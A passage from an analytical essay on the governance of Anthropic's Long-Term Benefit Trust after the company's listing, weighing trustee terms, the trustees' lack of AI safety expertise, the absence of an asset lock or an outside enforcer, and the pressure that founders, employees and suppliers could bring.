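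Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew without limit. The trustees themselves decide who stays, so management can't get rid of a difficult one by refusing to reappoint her. But the other trustees could remove a lone dissenter when her term ends, which is always within a year. Longer terms would protect her better, though they would also keep a poor trustee in place for longer.

The criticism that the trust lacks AI safety expertise is the hardest of these to answer. Mowshowitz called the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its membership supports this. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026, used to chair the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national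 security. Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only Shah remains. Paul Christiano, one of those who left, is among the best-known researchers on keeping AI systems under control.

Shah and his colleagues are distinguished, and central banking may be decent preparation for resisting market pressure. But the trust's most important task may one day be to recognise that a model is dangerous when the company's executives insist that it isn't. Four trustees without a background in AI safety could hire advisers, but they would still have to rely on the company's own staff for much of the evidence. OpenAI's board had the same difficulty when it depended on executives who later wouldn't defend its decision.

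The prospectus also worried Mowshowitz because he thought it played down both the danger from advanced AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It presented the use of AI to build better AI as central to the business and warned that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Lawyers write prospectuses defensively, so the tone is poor evidence of what executives would do. But it will shape what shareholders expect, and staff whose savings are in the stock will hear the same message every quarter.

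### How the lock does on each test

On paper, Anthropic's lock is strongest in limiting who can vote it away. Public investors and business partners can't remove it, whatever premium a buyer offers, as long as at least three founders remain and stay broadly united. Staff can't remove it alone, but founders and staff together can, and that group includes nearly everyone at the company who would need persuading.

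Anthropic does worst on who would receive the money if it gave up its mission. It has no asset lock and no profit cap. If the founders, employees and board all agreed to give up the mission, staff and investors would keep the whole rise in value except what the Public Benefit Fund and earlier pledges direct elsewhere. Italian cooperatives must give up their reserves even if every member votes to change the rules. Anthropic's lock therefore relies much more on who controls the company than on removing the financial incentive to abandon the mission.

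The trust also lacks a clear independent enforcer. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises it as California's and Delaware's supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it said that the company and long-standing shareholders with large enough stakes could enforce the trust's terms, but both would usually profit from a weak trust. The trustees can remove the directors they chose without going to court, which is quicker, but if they do nothing, nobody outside the company and those shareholders has a clear right to act.

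Ortutay found that experts thought the filing left Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. That leeway would be an obstacle for a shareholder who did sue, because a company that sets its own measure will seldom fail it. The trustees could reduce the problem by publishing a short list of things their directors would never approve.

A walkout is harder to assess. The trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive only if all four voted to do so. He could then put pressure on them from outside the company's legal structure, as Sam Altman did in 2023, when nobody had a legal means of overruling OpenAI's directors. Unlike Altman, Amodei could also respond from within that structure. He would keep his board seat for as long as the founders chose to re-elect him, and he would still help decide how the Class F share was voted. He could also ask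 employees to use their Class E votes against the trust.

Anthropic is in a much stronger financial position than OpenAI was. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and Zinner reported that it would keep about $117 billion of the proceeds. If it had spent little in between, it would have close to $250 billion, against contractual commitments of $70.7 billion for the twelve months from the end of September. The board could resist investors for a year or two without the company running out of money. Resisting for longer would be difficult, because the commitments eventually total about $900 billion, which only a fast-growing business can meet.

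Anthropic's computing suppliers are a weaker point. Five of the seven buyers in the private sale provide it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and some hold rights over when it can draw on their financing or what happens if it misses rent. Zinner cautioned that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them as pressure. But Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, supplies it and builds rival models. Google would be as natural a place for departing researchers to go as Microsoft was for OpenAI's.

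The listing has also made employees cheaper to poach. In 2023 Microsoft had to promise to replace all the equity of OpenAI's staff. An employee who leaves a listed company keeps her vested shares and can sell them once any restrictions end, so a rival has to replace only her unvested equity. Anthropic's unvested equity includes about $85 billion of restricted stock units and an unknown amount of options. Replacing it for the whole workforce would take an enormous sum, but a rival could afford to do so for fifty people.

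None of this has been seriously tested. The trust's directors and the founders have had no public dispute, and nobody has made a serious bid for the company. Early in 2026 Anthropic lost government business because it refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. But the executives made that decision, and they might well have made it without a trust. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly.

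That test would be clearest if the trust's directors held back a model against the founders' wishes. If the share price then fell by 10%, the average employee would lose $4.4 million on paper, and the founders could immediately start asking for Class E votes.
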